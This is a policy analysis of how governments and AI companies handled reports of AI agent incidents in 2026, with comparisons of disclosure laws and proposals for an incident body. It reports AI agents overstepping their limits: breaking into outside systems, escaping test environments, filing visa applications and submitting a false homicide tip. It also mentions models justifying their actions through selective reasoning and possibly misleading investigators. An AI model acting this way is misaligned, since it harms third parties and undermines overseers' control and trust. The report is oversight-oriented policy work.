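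The White House first responded by offering to test new models before their release. By 3 August, its cybersecurity officials had reportedly finished outlining a framework under which companies could voluntarily submit models to the government for this testing. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) links the framework to the companies' disclosures, but officials had probably started work on it before Anthropic's disclosure, which came only four days before 3 August.

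Five weeks later, the framework still gave companies no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before their release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The White House also planned to keep the framework confidential, and the companies that had helped with it were largely relying on memory. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below their threshold for a mandatory report under state law. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, GovAI notes.

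Officials were more friendly than critical toward AI companies in late September. Gold (2026) wrote in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that the technology executives visiting Washington that week were "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded". On 29 September the heads of AI companies met President Trump at the White House and agreed to a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the plan "morally binding", but it had no legal force. He also set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

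### What the Force said in October

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on several more incidents. A model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. In another incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

These incidents seem to have done less damage than the summer's break-ins. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems. The police website flagged the tip as spam, so homicide detectives never received it. Yet the federal government responded much more harshly than it had in August, probably in part because the model had used the government's own systems this time. The Force was also less than two weeks old and had not yet done anything,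 and incidents had been accumulating for months.

The Force's statement combined several kinds of message, which the table separates.

| Purpose | The Force's words |
|---|---|
| Stating facts | Anthropic found the incidents "in late September"; there was "no ongoing similar activity" |
| Criticising the incidents | "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" |
| Warning about delay | "delayed notification" is among the things that "will not be tolerated" |
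| Demanding publicity | "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public" |
| Demanding reports from every company | "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" |
| Demanding repairs | "remedy any and all harm"; "implement concrete safeguards" |

The harshest word is "fraudulent", which normally implies an intention to deceive. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the visa form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone at Anthropic meant to deceive the State Department. The Force was also criticising Anthropic over facts the company had just volunteered, which could discourage other companies from being open.

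The warning about delay works in the opposite direction. The Force addressed it to all AI companies and did not directly accuse Anthropic of being late. But most readers would connect it to Anthropic, because the Force mentioned in the same statement that the company had known since late September.

The Force expected a company that reported an incident to the government to disclose it publicly as well. In aviation and cybersecurity, by contrast, governments have often promised confidentiality to get reports. Public disclosure helps people who need to protect themselves, but companies lose the option of giving a frank account in confidence.

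The Force didn't define "incident", say which office companies should call, or say whether "immediately" meant after the event or after the company discovered it. It gave Anthropic no credit for coming forward. It insisted that reporting was "not optional" but, as Curi and colleagues pointed out, didn't specify any penalty.

The obligation to report incidents looked weaker the following week. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Force had already told companies to report incidents immediately, but it had no system for them to do so, and it assigned one of its leaders, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, to design one. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents.

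Companies still had reason to worry about what the government might do with a report. The Force's leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, so a company reporting to the Force was also telling the head of an agency that could take it to court. Days after the September accord, the commission had signalled that it might take legal action against AI companies over unsafe products, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. American pilots, by contrast, report to NASA because it can't punish them.

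It was unclear how much damage a lawsuit could do. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House wanted lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubted whether American law covered agents acting against instructions. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) expected disputes over who would have to pay. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to describe an incident promptly but say as little as possible about who was at fault.

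### The complaint about delay in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia police were more direct than the Force, calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

| | False police tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Model submitted them | 18 July | May and August |
| Anthropic found out | 28 September | Late September |
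| Anthropic told the agency affected | 7 October | 8 October |
| Anthropic published its report | 9 October | 9 October |

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, so nearly 90% of the delay passed before the company knew there was anything to report. Anthropic might have needed the nine days to check the facts, or it might have waited too long. It found the tip the day before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended the White House meeting, but there is no evidence that he knew about it then.

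A company can shorten the time between an incident and its discovery only by monitoring its models better, and the police were reasonable to ask for that. But their complaint also shows how criticism of delay can discourage disclosure. If a company searches its records in December and finds an incident from May, officials who count from the date of the incident will consider it seven months late already and rebuke it however quickly it discloses. Device makers with a backlog of old complaints face the same problem. If officials count from the date of discovery instead, the company can still report on time and need not fear searching its records.

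Police officials said they didn't know the tip was false, or that an AI model had sent it, until Anthropic told them. The tip was in a spam folder, so they might never have found out otherwise. Hugging Face is a technology company that could investigate the breach of its systems itself, so it would have been much harder for OpenAI to keep that incident secret.

The Force's demand for publicity did not cause Anthropic to publish its October report. The company had already told the police that it would publish an account that Friday, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Officials could have influenced the report's contents, but there is no clear sign that they did. The report included the embarrassing detail that Anthropic's instructions to the model had banned several risky actions but "did not rule out form submissions".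 It did not describe the other government agencies' involvement in detail, even though the Force wanted "full transparency". A State Department official disclosed the department's role and the number of applications.

### The change in November

At a White House meeting on 12 November, five weeks after the Force's statement, its officials recommended that federal agencies ease liability to encourage AI companies to disclose incidents (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). According to an official cited by 金融界, who asked for anonymity because the meeting was private, the Force's officials said that the standards agencies had used to decide when a cybersecurity incident called for regulatory action might be out of date and might discourage the sharing of important information. They asked agencies to limit companies' liability for the next 12 months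 or longer.

In October the Force had publicly threatened companies with unspecified consequences. In November it privately asked agencies to specify the consequences and limit them. Both times, it wanted to hear about incidents. In the disclosure model's terms, it had first tried to make silence less attractive to companies and then tried to make disclosure more attractive.

The two approaches can work together. The EPA, for example, offered steel mills leniency shortly before stepping up inspections. But the EPA made its offer in a letter to the companies, with published conditions, while companies learned of the Force's recommendation through an anonymous account of a closed meeting. Each agency still had to decide whether to follow the recommendation, and a company lawyer couldn't safely rely on it until an agency did.

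Even if every agency agreed to the reported recommendation, companies would still face most of the other costs of disclosure. Suppose a company expects an incident to cost it $2 million in federal penalties, $5 million in private lawsuits and $3 million in lost business. Removing the federal penalties would cut the total by only a fifth. The recommendation also would not stop a minister, a police department or the Force itself from publicly criticising a company that disclosed an incident.

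The official's mention of a chilling effect is notable because it came from the side that had made the threats, but it isn't evidence that reports had fallen. The remark was about agencies' older enforcement standards, not the October statement, and the account of it includes no figures. The official may have made it because officials had noticed companies holding back, or because companies had lobbied for leniency.

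In early December the government again sent mixed signals. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use advanced AI, and repeated its commitment to investigate and prosecute misconduct. The same day, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the Force and company leaders agreed deadlines for four goals of the September accord, including one for companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. If auditors can see a company's records, they could do more for disclosure than threats or leniency, because they make it more likely that someone outside the company will learn of an incident.

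### The European Commission's questions

In October, the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the developers of the most capable models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's breaches, including whether these had affected any organisations in the EU. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

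That is much more restrained than the Force's statement, but an investigation can still harm a company. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Investors and customers will also read a leaked plan to investigate as criticism, even though no official has put their name to it.

It is unclear whether the Commission can act, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' models broke out during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such cases. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

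Other developers will probably pay more attention to the reason for any fine than to the Commission's tone. If the Commission fined a company for poor risk assessment and relied mainly on the company's own public report, the next report would probably be less detailed. A fine for late or incomplete notification would not have that effect.

### Did disclosures change afterwards?

The October statement did not settle what companies must report. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

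Comparing the number of company posts before and after 9 October would be misleading. Curi and colleagues observed that posts about models misbehaving had already been increasing for several weeks when the Force spoke. A further increase might therefore have had nothing to do with the Force. A decrease might mean that companies had grown cautious or that they had finished publishing what they found in their summer searches.

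Early December was also too soon to count incidents, because only about eight weeks had passed since the statement. Anthropic had needed ten weeks to find the false tip and about seven months to find another incident. An agent could have done something similar in mid-October without anyone knowing by December.

The clearest change in how much detail was disclosed came before the October criticism. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity and found three break-ins. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents, it found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed. SecurityWeek reported that these contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July, according to The Next Web's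 *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

In August Anthropic had blamed a misconfigured test environment for giving the models access to the internet. In its fuller account, it added that the models had interpreted evidence selectively to justify their actions, and had been reckless. This explanation was more candid because it put some of the blame on Anthropic's own product instead of a contractor's mistake. Anthropic volunteered it after agreeing to let outsiders investigate, while Washington was mostly offering tests and audits. One company's behaviour can't show that outside investigation works better than public criticism, but the investigation helped in this case, since preparing for it turned up an incident that the company's own search had missed.

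Better detection is therefore one rival explanation for any later rise in disclosures. Several others would be hard to separate from the effect of the Force's words:

- Duties were changing. The EU gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, and Michael was designing a federal reporting system. If companies start sending incidents to that system, officials could receive more reports while the public sees fewer.
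- Lawsuits had begun. An AI safety group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which gives every developer's lawyers a reason to edit what the company says about its own incidents.
- By late October Anthropic had filed papers for a planned sale of shares to the public. Investors can sue over serious problems that such papers leave out, so a company in that position may prefer to reveal them early, in careful wording.
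- Agents were becoming more capable and people were using them for more tasks, so the number of incidents may have grown. Greater capability can't be the whole explanation, because the false police tip came from one of Anthropic's smaller models.

The share sale affected only Anthropic, and the lawsuit was against OpenAI, so comparing companies could help to isolate the effects of these two events. It would help less with the Force's statement, which named Anthropic but addressed its demands to every AI company. Officials had therefore criticised or warned every American developer.

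The speed of notification may be easier to study than the number of incidents, provided companies publish the date they discovered each one. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the false tip, which is a rough baseline. If several developers later notified the people affected within a day or two of discovery, that would suggest the pressure over delay had worked, though the federal guidance published a week after the statement might also have contributed. A company could meet a demand for immediate notice by sending two sentences on the first day and nothing afterwards, so anyone measuring speed would also have to read the reports.

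## What must AI companies report now, and who may use the reports?

The Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October that they "must immediately disclose" incidents, but no general federal law required them to. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to publish it unless the incident also exposes data, harms consumers, matters to investors or triggers an industry's own rules.

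Some companies have been slow to disclose incidents. When an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI took a month to tell the government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta, who describe both cases, wrote at the end of November that no such breakout had clearly met the reporting threshold in the state laws.

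### The rules as of December 2026

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act | The Force's demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Not in force until 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | No legal force |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models, the most capable kind | Developers of frontier models | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Every AI developer |
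| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | Essentially the same | "Serious incident" | "Incident", undefined |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | "Immediately" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office | Those affected and the public |
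| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | None specified |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | The new office can make rules | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | None offered |
| May officials name the company? | Not in the state's yearly report, but there is no general ban | The new office can make rules | Yes, for example when announcing an investigation | Yes, and they have |

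SB 53 covers very few incidents because of how it defines them. It counts four things as a critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. A catastrophe here means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
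- A developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

If a model breaks into a company's systems without hurting anyone, the incident could therefore normally qualify only under the fourth heading, and only if the model had also deceived its developer.

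New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that most of the late amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the shorter, 72-hour deadline among the Act's marked departures from California's law. Illinois has also adopted a 72-hour deadline from 2027. Both states use essentially California's definition, so they will get faster reports of the same rare events.

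The New York reports may also be short. They must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer could probably meet those requirements in a paragraph, without explaining why its safeguards failed or who knew about the problem.

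Fines in the two states are small for companies of this size. An earlier version of New York's bill would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*. For a developer with yearly sales of $10 billion, the EU's maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. A large American developer considering hiding an incident probably has more to fear from customers and the press than from either state's fine.

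The EU's deadline is vague, but its voluntary code of practice is more specific. Developers who sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must also send updates until they have resolved the incident, which makes it harder to submit only a brief initial report.

Two federal rules on cyberattacks come closest to a national reporting duty, but neither fits well. The SEC's four-day rule applies only to companies with public investors. The SEC wrote it for attacks on a company's own systems, so it fits poorly when the company's model carries out the attack. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the 72-hour rule for critical infrastructure was still waiting for White House review on 10 November, more than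 four years after Congress passed the underlying law. Meanwhile, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had expanded its existing form to collect more detail about attackers' techniques.

### Control incidents and near misses

A week after the Force made its demand, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gave a much more careful definition of what companies might report. Three federal agencies published this guidance: CISA; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.

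The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator placed on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. So if the agent obeys a command that a hacker hid in a web page, the guidance doesn't treat that action as the primary cause of a control incident.

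A control near miss is an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but didn't become one. Suppose an agent finds a password that would let it leave its test environment, and a monitor shuts it down before it can use the password. The company has had a near miss and has learned that somebody left a password where an agent could find it.

The definition of a control incident is usefully broader than SB 53's. It includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, as well as breaches of implicit limits. For example, Anthropic's instructions to the model that sent the false police tip didn't rule out submitting forms, but few people would take that as permission to invent evidence about a murder.

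The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. The visa applications were apparently only a control incident, since nobody had hacked the State Department. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident, so one event could properly lead to two reports.

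Four days later, the NSA made the definition less clear. Its press release described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). That wording might exclude an agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a company's network but include one that obeyed a hacker's hidden command. A company that wanted to report less could use whichever definition covered fewer of its incidents.

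Under voluntary guidance, companies can report both control incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA, as Hoefer explains. The guidance also recommends that they notify the people affected, share information publicly, set up a channel for outsiders to report problems, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and analyze the root cause.

None of the three agencies can fine an AI developer over a control incident, but companies get no equivalent of the immunity the FAA gives pilots who report to NASA. The reporting channels were also new. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work, along with dividing responsibilities between a model's developer and the businesses that use it.

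### What each government could do with a report on Hugging Face

California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below their reporting threshold. According to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so Hugging Face could have filed a report there. This makes exposure more likely when an incident has an outside victim, but only if the incident meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

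If the breach had qualified, the Office of Emergency Services or the state's attorney general could have sent OpenAI's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They would first have had to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The list doesn't include the risk that other companies will report less.

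The report would also have been exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist couldn't have forced the state to release it. But the exemption wouldn't have stopped officials from talking about it. A governor who had read the report could still have criticised OpenAI at a press conference. The attorney general, who enforces SB 53, could also have received the report, and California has nothing like Australia's limited use rule.

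The main public record will be an annual report on critical safety incidents from California's Office of Emergency Services to the legislature. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 requires the office to combine the incidents and remove names. If none of the year's breakouts qualified as critical safety incidents, the report could be almost empty, and a legislator who read only the total might conclude that 2026 had few serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, notes that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

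New York's law would have made little difference to the breach even if it had been in force, because it uses the same definition. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the law's new office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. If the federal government finishes designing its own system, a developer might be able to follow that instead.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, though it may not have been required to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and the break-in arguably caused none of them. Under Commission guidance, cybersecurity breaches count, but Fischer and Presta point out that it isn't binding.

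The AI Office judged OpenAI's account insufficient, and by December the Commission was reportedly preparing a formal investigation. This could discourage other developers from sending the AI Office anything they aren't clearly required to. But the breach was public, so the Commission could have questioned OpenAI even without a notification, and sending nothing might have looked worse. Competitors may not learn much from the notification because, as GovAI notes, the EU requires neither an independent investigation of an incident nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

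If the October guidance had existed in July, OpenAI could have reported to a federal agency: NIST, the NSA or CISA. But Hoefer warns that plaintiffs and prosecutors could also use a candid account.

This problem may be worse for AI developers than for most companies. The main American law against hacking requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own. Merken and Scarcella report that the Justice Department could still argue that the developer recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. Such a case would depend on what people at the company knew beforehand, so the developer's lawyers have most reason to remove the details that would make a report candid.

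### Four incidents out of 307

Investors could learn about AI incidents from companies' SEC filings, but the filings rarely mention them. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 to 21 American companies. They then searched each company's annual reports, quarterly reports and announcements of important events from the 12 months after each incident.

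| Most specific thing the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It covered both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the rest. The study didn't check whether companies had added the language after the incident, so some of it may have been in their filings for years.

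The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly had financial or legal consequences. Zillow, a property company that had used an algorithm to price houses it bought, reported an effect of about $304 million. General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise. Companies were not clearly more likely to disclose severe incidents. They disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 5 of the other 265, but with so few disclosures, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

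These results don't show that companies concealed anything. The database relies on press coverage, so the incidents were already public, and the study rated the harm from 215 of them as limited. Companies generally have to tell investors only what is material, and an embarrassing answer from a chatbot is unlikely to affect the value of Alphabet much, which accounted for 86 of the incidents. The study also left out press releases, company websites and calls with investors, where a company might have said more.

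The search could also have missed some disclosures. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents without relying on keywords and found nothing they had overlooked. But only 20 of the 40 came from the 278 incidents with general language. With no misses among 20, the miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, which would mean nearly 40 overlooked disclosures. Even then, companies would have disclosed only about 15% of the incidents, so the main finding would still hold.

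Chincholikar and Chawla offer their figures as a baseline for judging new reporting laws, but the figures would be a poor baseline for judging the effect of officials' criticism. In a record covering more than seven years, companies described only four incidents to investors, so a rebuke that doubled that number would add only four more. The study also excluded 243 incidents because the companies involved were private, as Anthropic still was when the Force criticised it.

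## What should an AI incident body say in public, and when?

Existing laws would not cover most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026, and they do little to control what officials say about the incidents they would cover. A government could set up an AI incident body to receive reports from AI companies, investigate the serious ones and publish the lessons. Other industries offer some guidance on how to design it, but the evidence is much stronger for some choices than for others.

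In September 2026, GovAI made seven recommendations that address much of this question. One is to try out safe harbours, which reduce or waive penalties for companies that report under set conditions.

| GovAI's recommendation | How strong is the support? |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Mixed. Near misses teach a lot, but companies can easily hide them |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Strong. Most of the 2026 incidents began in companies' own tests |
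| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Moderate. Preparing for one led Anthropic to a break-in that its own search had missed |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Sensible but untested |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Strong. Nobody can investigate an incident without records |
| Pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports | Moderate for individuals, weak for companies |
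| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Strong. Southwest kept breaking safety orders while the FAA accepted its disclosures without checking the repairs |

GovAI is right to propose a pilot of safe harbours instead of a permanent scheme, since there is little evidence that safe harbours make companies more candid. None of the seven recommendations deals directly with what officials say in public.

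### Separate the investigators from the enforcers

In the nine industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, few reporting systems were meant both to help people learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable for them. The two goals usually require opposite designs, because a company that expects a fine won't volunteer much information. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

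There is moderate evidence for separating the body that receives incident reports from the regulator. Pilots began reporting once NASA replaced the FAA as the recipient, but they gained immunity at the same time. Freight railways could also report to NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined that scheme. An independent recipient therefore seems to help, but it isn't enough on its own.

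NIST could host the incident body, since it can't fine anyone. The Super Intelligence Force would be a poor choice while one of its leaders also runs the Federal Trade Commission. Industry has proposed a third option, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* describes it as a Linux Foundation proposal built around participating organisations, with governments only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the article and once reported his own airspace mistake to NASA, argues that the aviation reporting system works because NASA is public and has no commercial interest in the outcome. Companies might trust a body they ran themselves, but the public would have less reason to trust it.

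The incident body would also need protection from the government that created it. In 2021 Harvard's Belfer Center brought together over 70 experts to plan a version of the NTSB for cyber incidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board came closest to that, but the government later dismissed its members. Fixed terms, written into law, would make such dismissals harder. Congress has at least one bill to build on, the FRONTIER Act, which two representatives introduced in July, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. But the new Congress would have to start over on the bill in January.

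Enforcers still need to hear about serious incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. No one has evidence this good for the benefits of confidential reporting by companies.

One way to get both benefits is to ask for two documents. The first would be a short notice of the dates, what happened and who might be harmed, which the regulator could use freely. The second would be a detailed account of what failed and who knew, which would go only to the incident body. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues for tying reporting requirements to public purposes. Here the notice would protect people and support enforcement, and the detailed account would help other developers avoid the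 same failure.

### Require reports of serious incidents and protect near misses

Under California's law and those that copy it, a company may not know whether it must report an incident until it has decided whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophe has become more likely. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this is backwards, because reports are meant to help answer such questions. They would require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or show a failure of safety or security.

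A lawyer could still argue over the word "unexpected". A simpler rule would require a notice, whether or not there was harm, whenever an agent acts on somebody else's system without permission, someone steals a model's weights, or staff try to stop an agent and can't. Good evidence supports closing loopholes. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% when states stopped exempting breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key, according to Kesari.

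The notice could be due within 72 hours of discovery, and the detailed account later. Arnold and Llerena also suggest starting with a simple notice when fuller reporting would interfere with the company's response. SAFE would allow four business days for a confidential report and 30 days for preliminary public findings, according to TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*. Reporting in stages is common and sensible, but nobody seems to have measured whether it makes the later reports more candid.

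Near misses are a harder case. GovAI would require companies to report them. Wei and Heim found that near-miss schemes tend to be voluntary, and that researchers agree people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. One estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful incidents. At the top of that range, a developer with 10 harmful incidents a year would have 3,000 near misses, too many to investigate.

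One compromise is to require each developer to report every quarter how many near misses it recorded, even if it recorded none, while keeping the details voluntary and fully protected. Officials shouldn't criticise a company for a high number, since the company may simply have better monitoring. This proposal follows from the economics of disclosure and has not been tested directly.

### Limit who may use a detailed account

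The law could stop regulators from using a company's detailed account against it, as Australia's limited use rule does, while leaving them free to investigate with their own powers. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't order the reports' release. But the survey measured what individuals intended to do. The evidence that such protection would lead companies to report more is weak, and the best of it is two anecdotes from people who favour the Australian rule.

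Three details of the legal protection would matter to a company's lawyers. First, it should cover the contents of the account whichever agency holds a copy, because an Australian flying college lost its protection by giving its own report to a second agency. Second, it should apply abroad. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the Act lets European regulators share what they receive with their American counterparts, so a developer reporting in Europe has to consider American regulators too. Third, it shouldn't cover lies. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* combines safe harbours with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

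Leaks are a separate danger, because an agent's records can include passwords and customers' data. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that attackers might target the reporting system itself. Developers could keep the raw records on their own premises, protected from changes, and let investigators read them there.

### Find the incidents that companies don't report

Leniency and criticism will do little if a company expects nobody to find out about an incident. Most studies of the EPA's Audit Policy found that inspections, or the threat of them, led companies to disclose violations, though one did not, so the evidence for independent checks for incidents is fairly good.

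Outsiders know about many incidents, but they seldom tell the government. In a European poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. An AI incident body should therefore require companies to forward serious complaints, as drug makers must, and should also open its own public hotline. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only two organisations actively collecting reports of AI incidents from the public.

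Other companies could report some of the incidents that developers miss. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never learn what an agent built on it has done. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore calls for reports from the whole supply chain and cheaper ways of making them. Overlapping sources can work well in aviation, where one study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA, which drew on at least 11 reporting systems.

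News coverage is a poor substitute. The AI Incident Database has tried since 2023 to record how developers respond to the incidents it collects from the press. Richards, Benn and Zilka report in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that only 5.8% of new incidents had a response.

Investigators also need records. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. EU rules require some logs to be kept for at least six months, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns may be too short. Anthropic didn't find a January break-in until August. A developer that deleted its records after six months would no longer have had the January records to search, so two years would be a safer minimum.

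Auditors could then check a random sample of those records. They shouldn't rely on asking the model what it did, since Matias and Zhang argue that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators.

### Publish the lessons, and don't promise anonymity

Accascina's rule is "reports confidential, lessons public". He would let a company correct mistakes in a draft and point out specific dangers in publishing it, but wouldn't let the company alone decide whether publication was safe. The case for publishing the lessons is strong, because surgeons who couldn't see reports of stapler failures were worse off.

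Removing companies' names works less well for AI than for aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts only roughly five frontier labs. If the incident body described an unusual test, engineers at the other labs would probably guess whose it was. The body could make guessing harder by publishing several incidents together, some months later, without exact dates. It should also tell companies that somebody may still identify them. The legal limits on using a detailed account matter more than anonymity because they would hold even if anonymity failed.

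Developers can also exchange technical warnings directly with each other. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, treats this continuous exchange as separate from formal notices to government. Direct exchange could spread a fix faster than a public report, but only among those taking part.

### What officials should say at each stage

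The table sets out a protocol for officials.

| Stage | Who speaks | What they may say | What must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report arrives | The incident body, and only if the incident is already public | That it has a report, and whether any danger continues | Causes, blame and anything from the detailed account |
| During the investigation | The lead investigator | Confirmed facts, open questions and the date of the next update | Theories about the cause, and criticism of the incident |
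| People need a warning | The incident body or the agency responsible for the danger | What is dangerous, who is at risk and what to do, naming the company if necessary | Criticism of the company |
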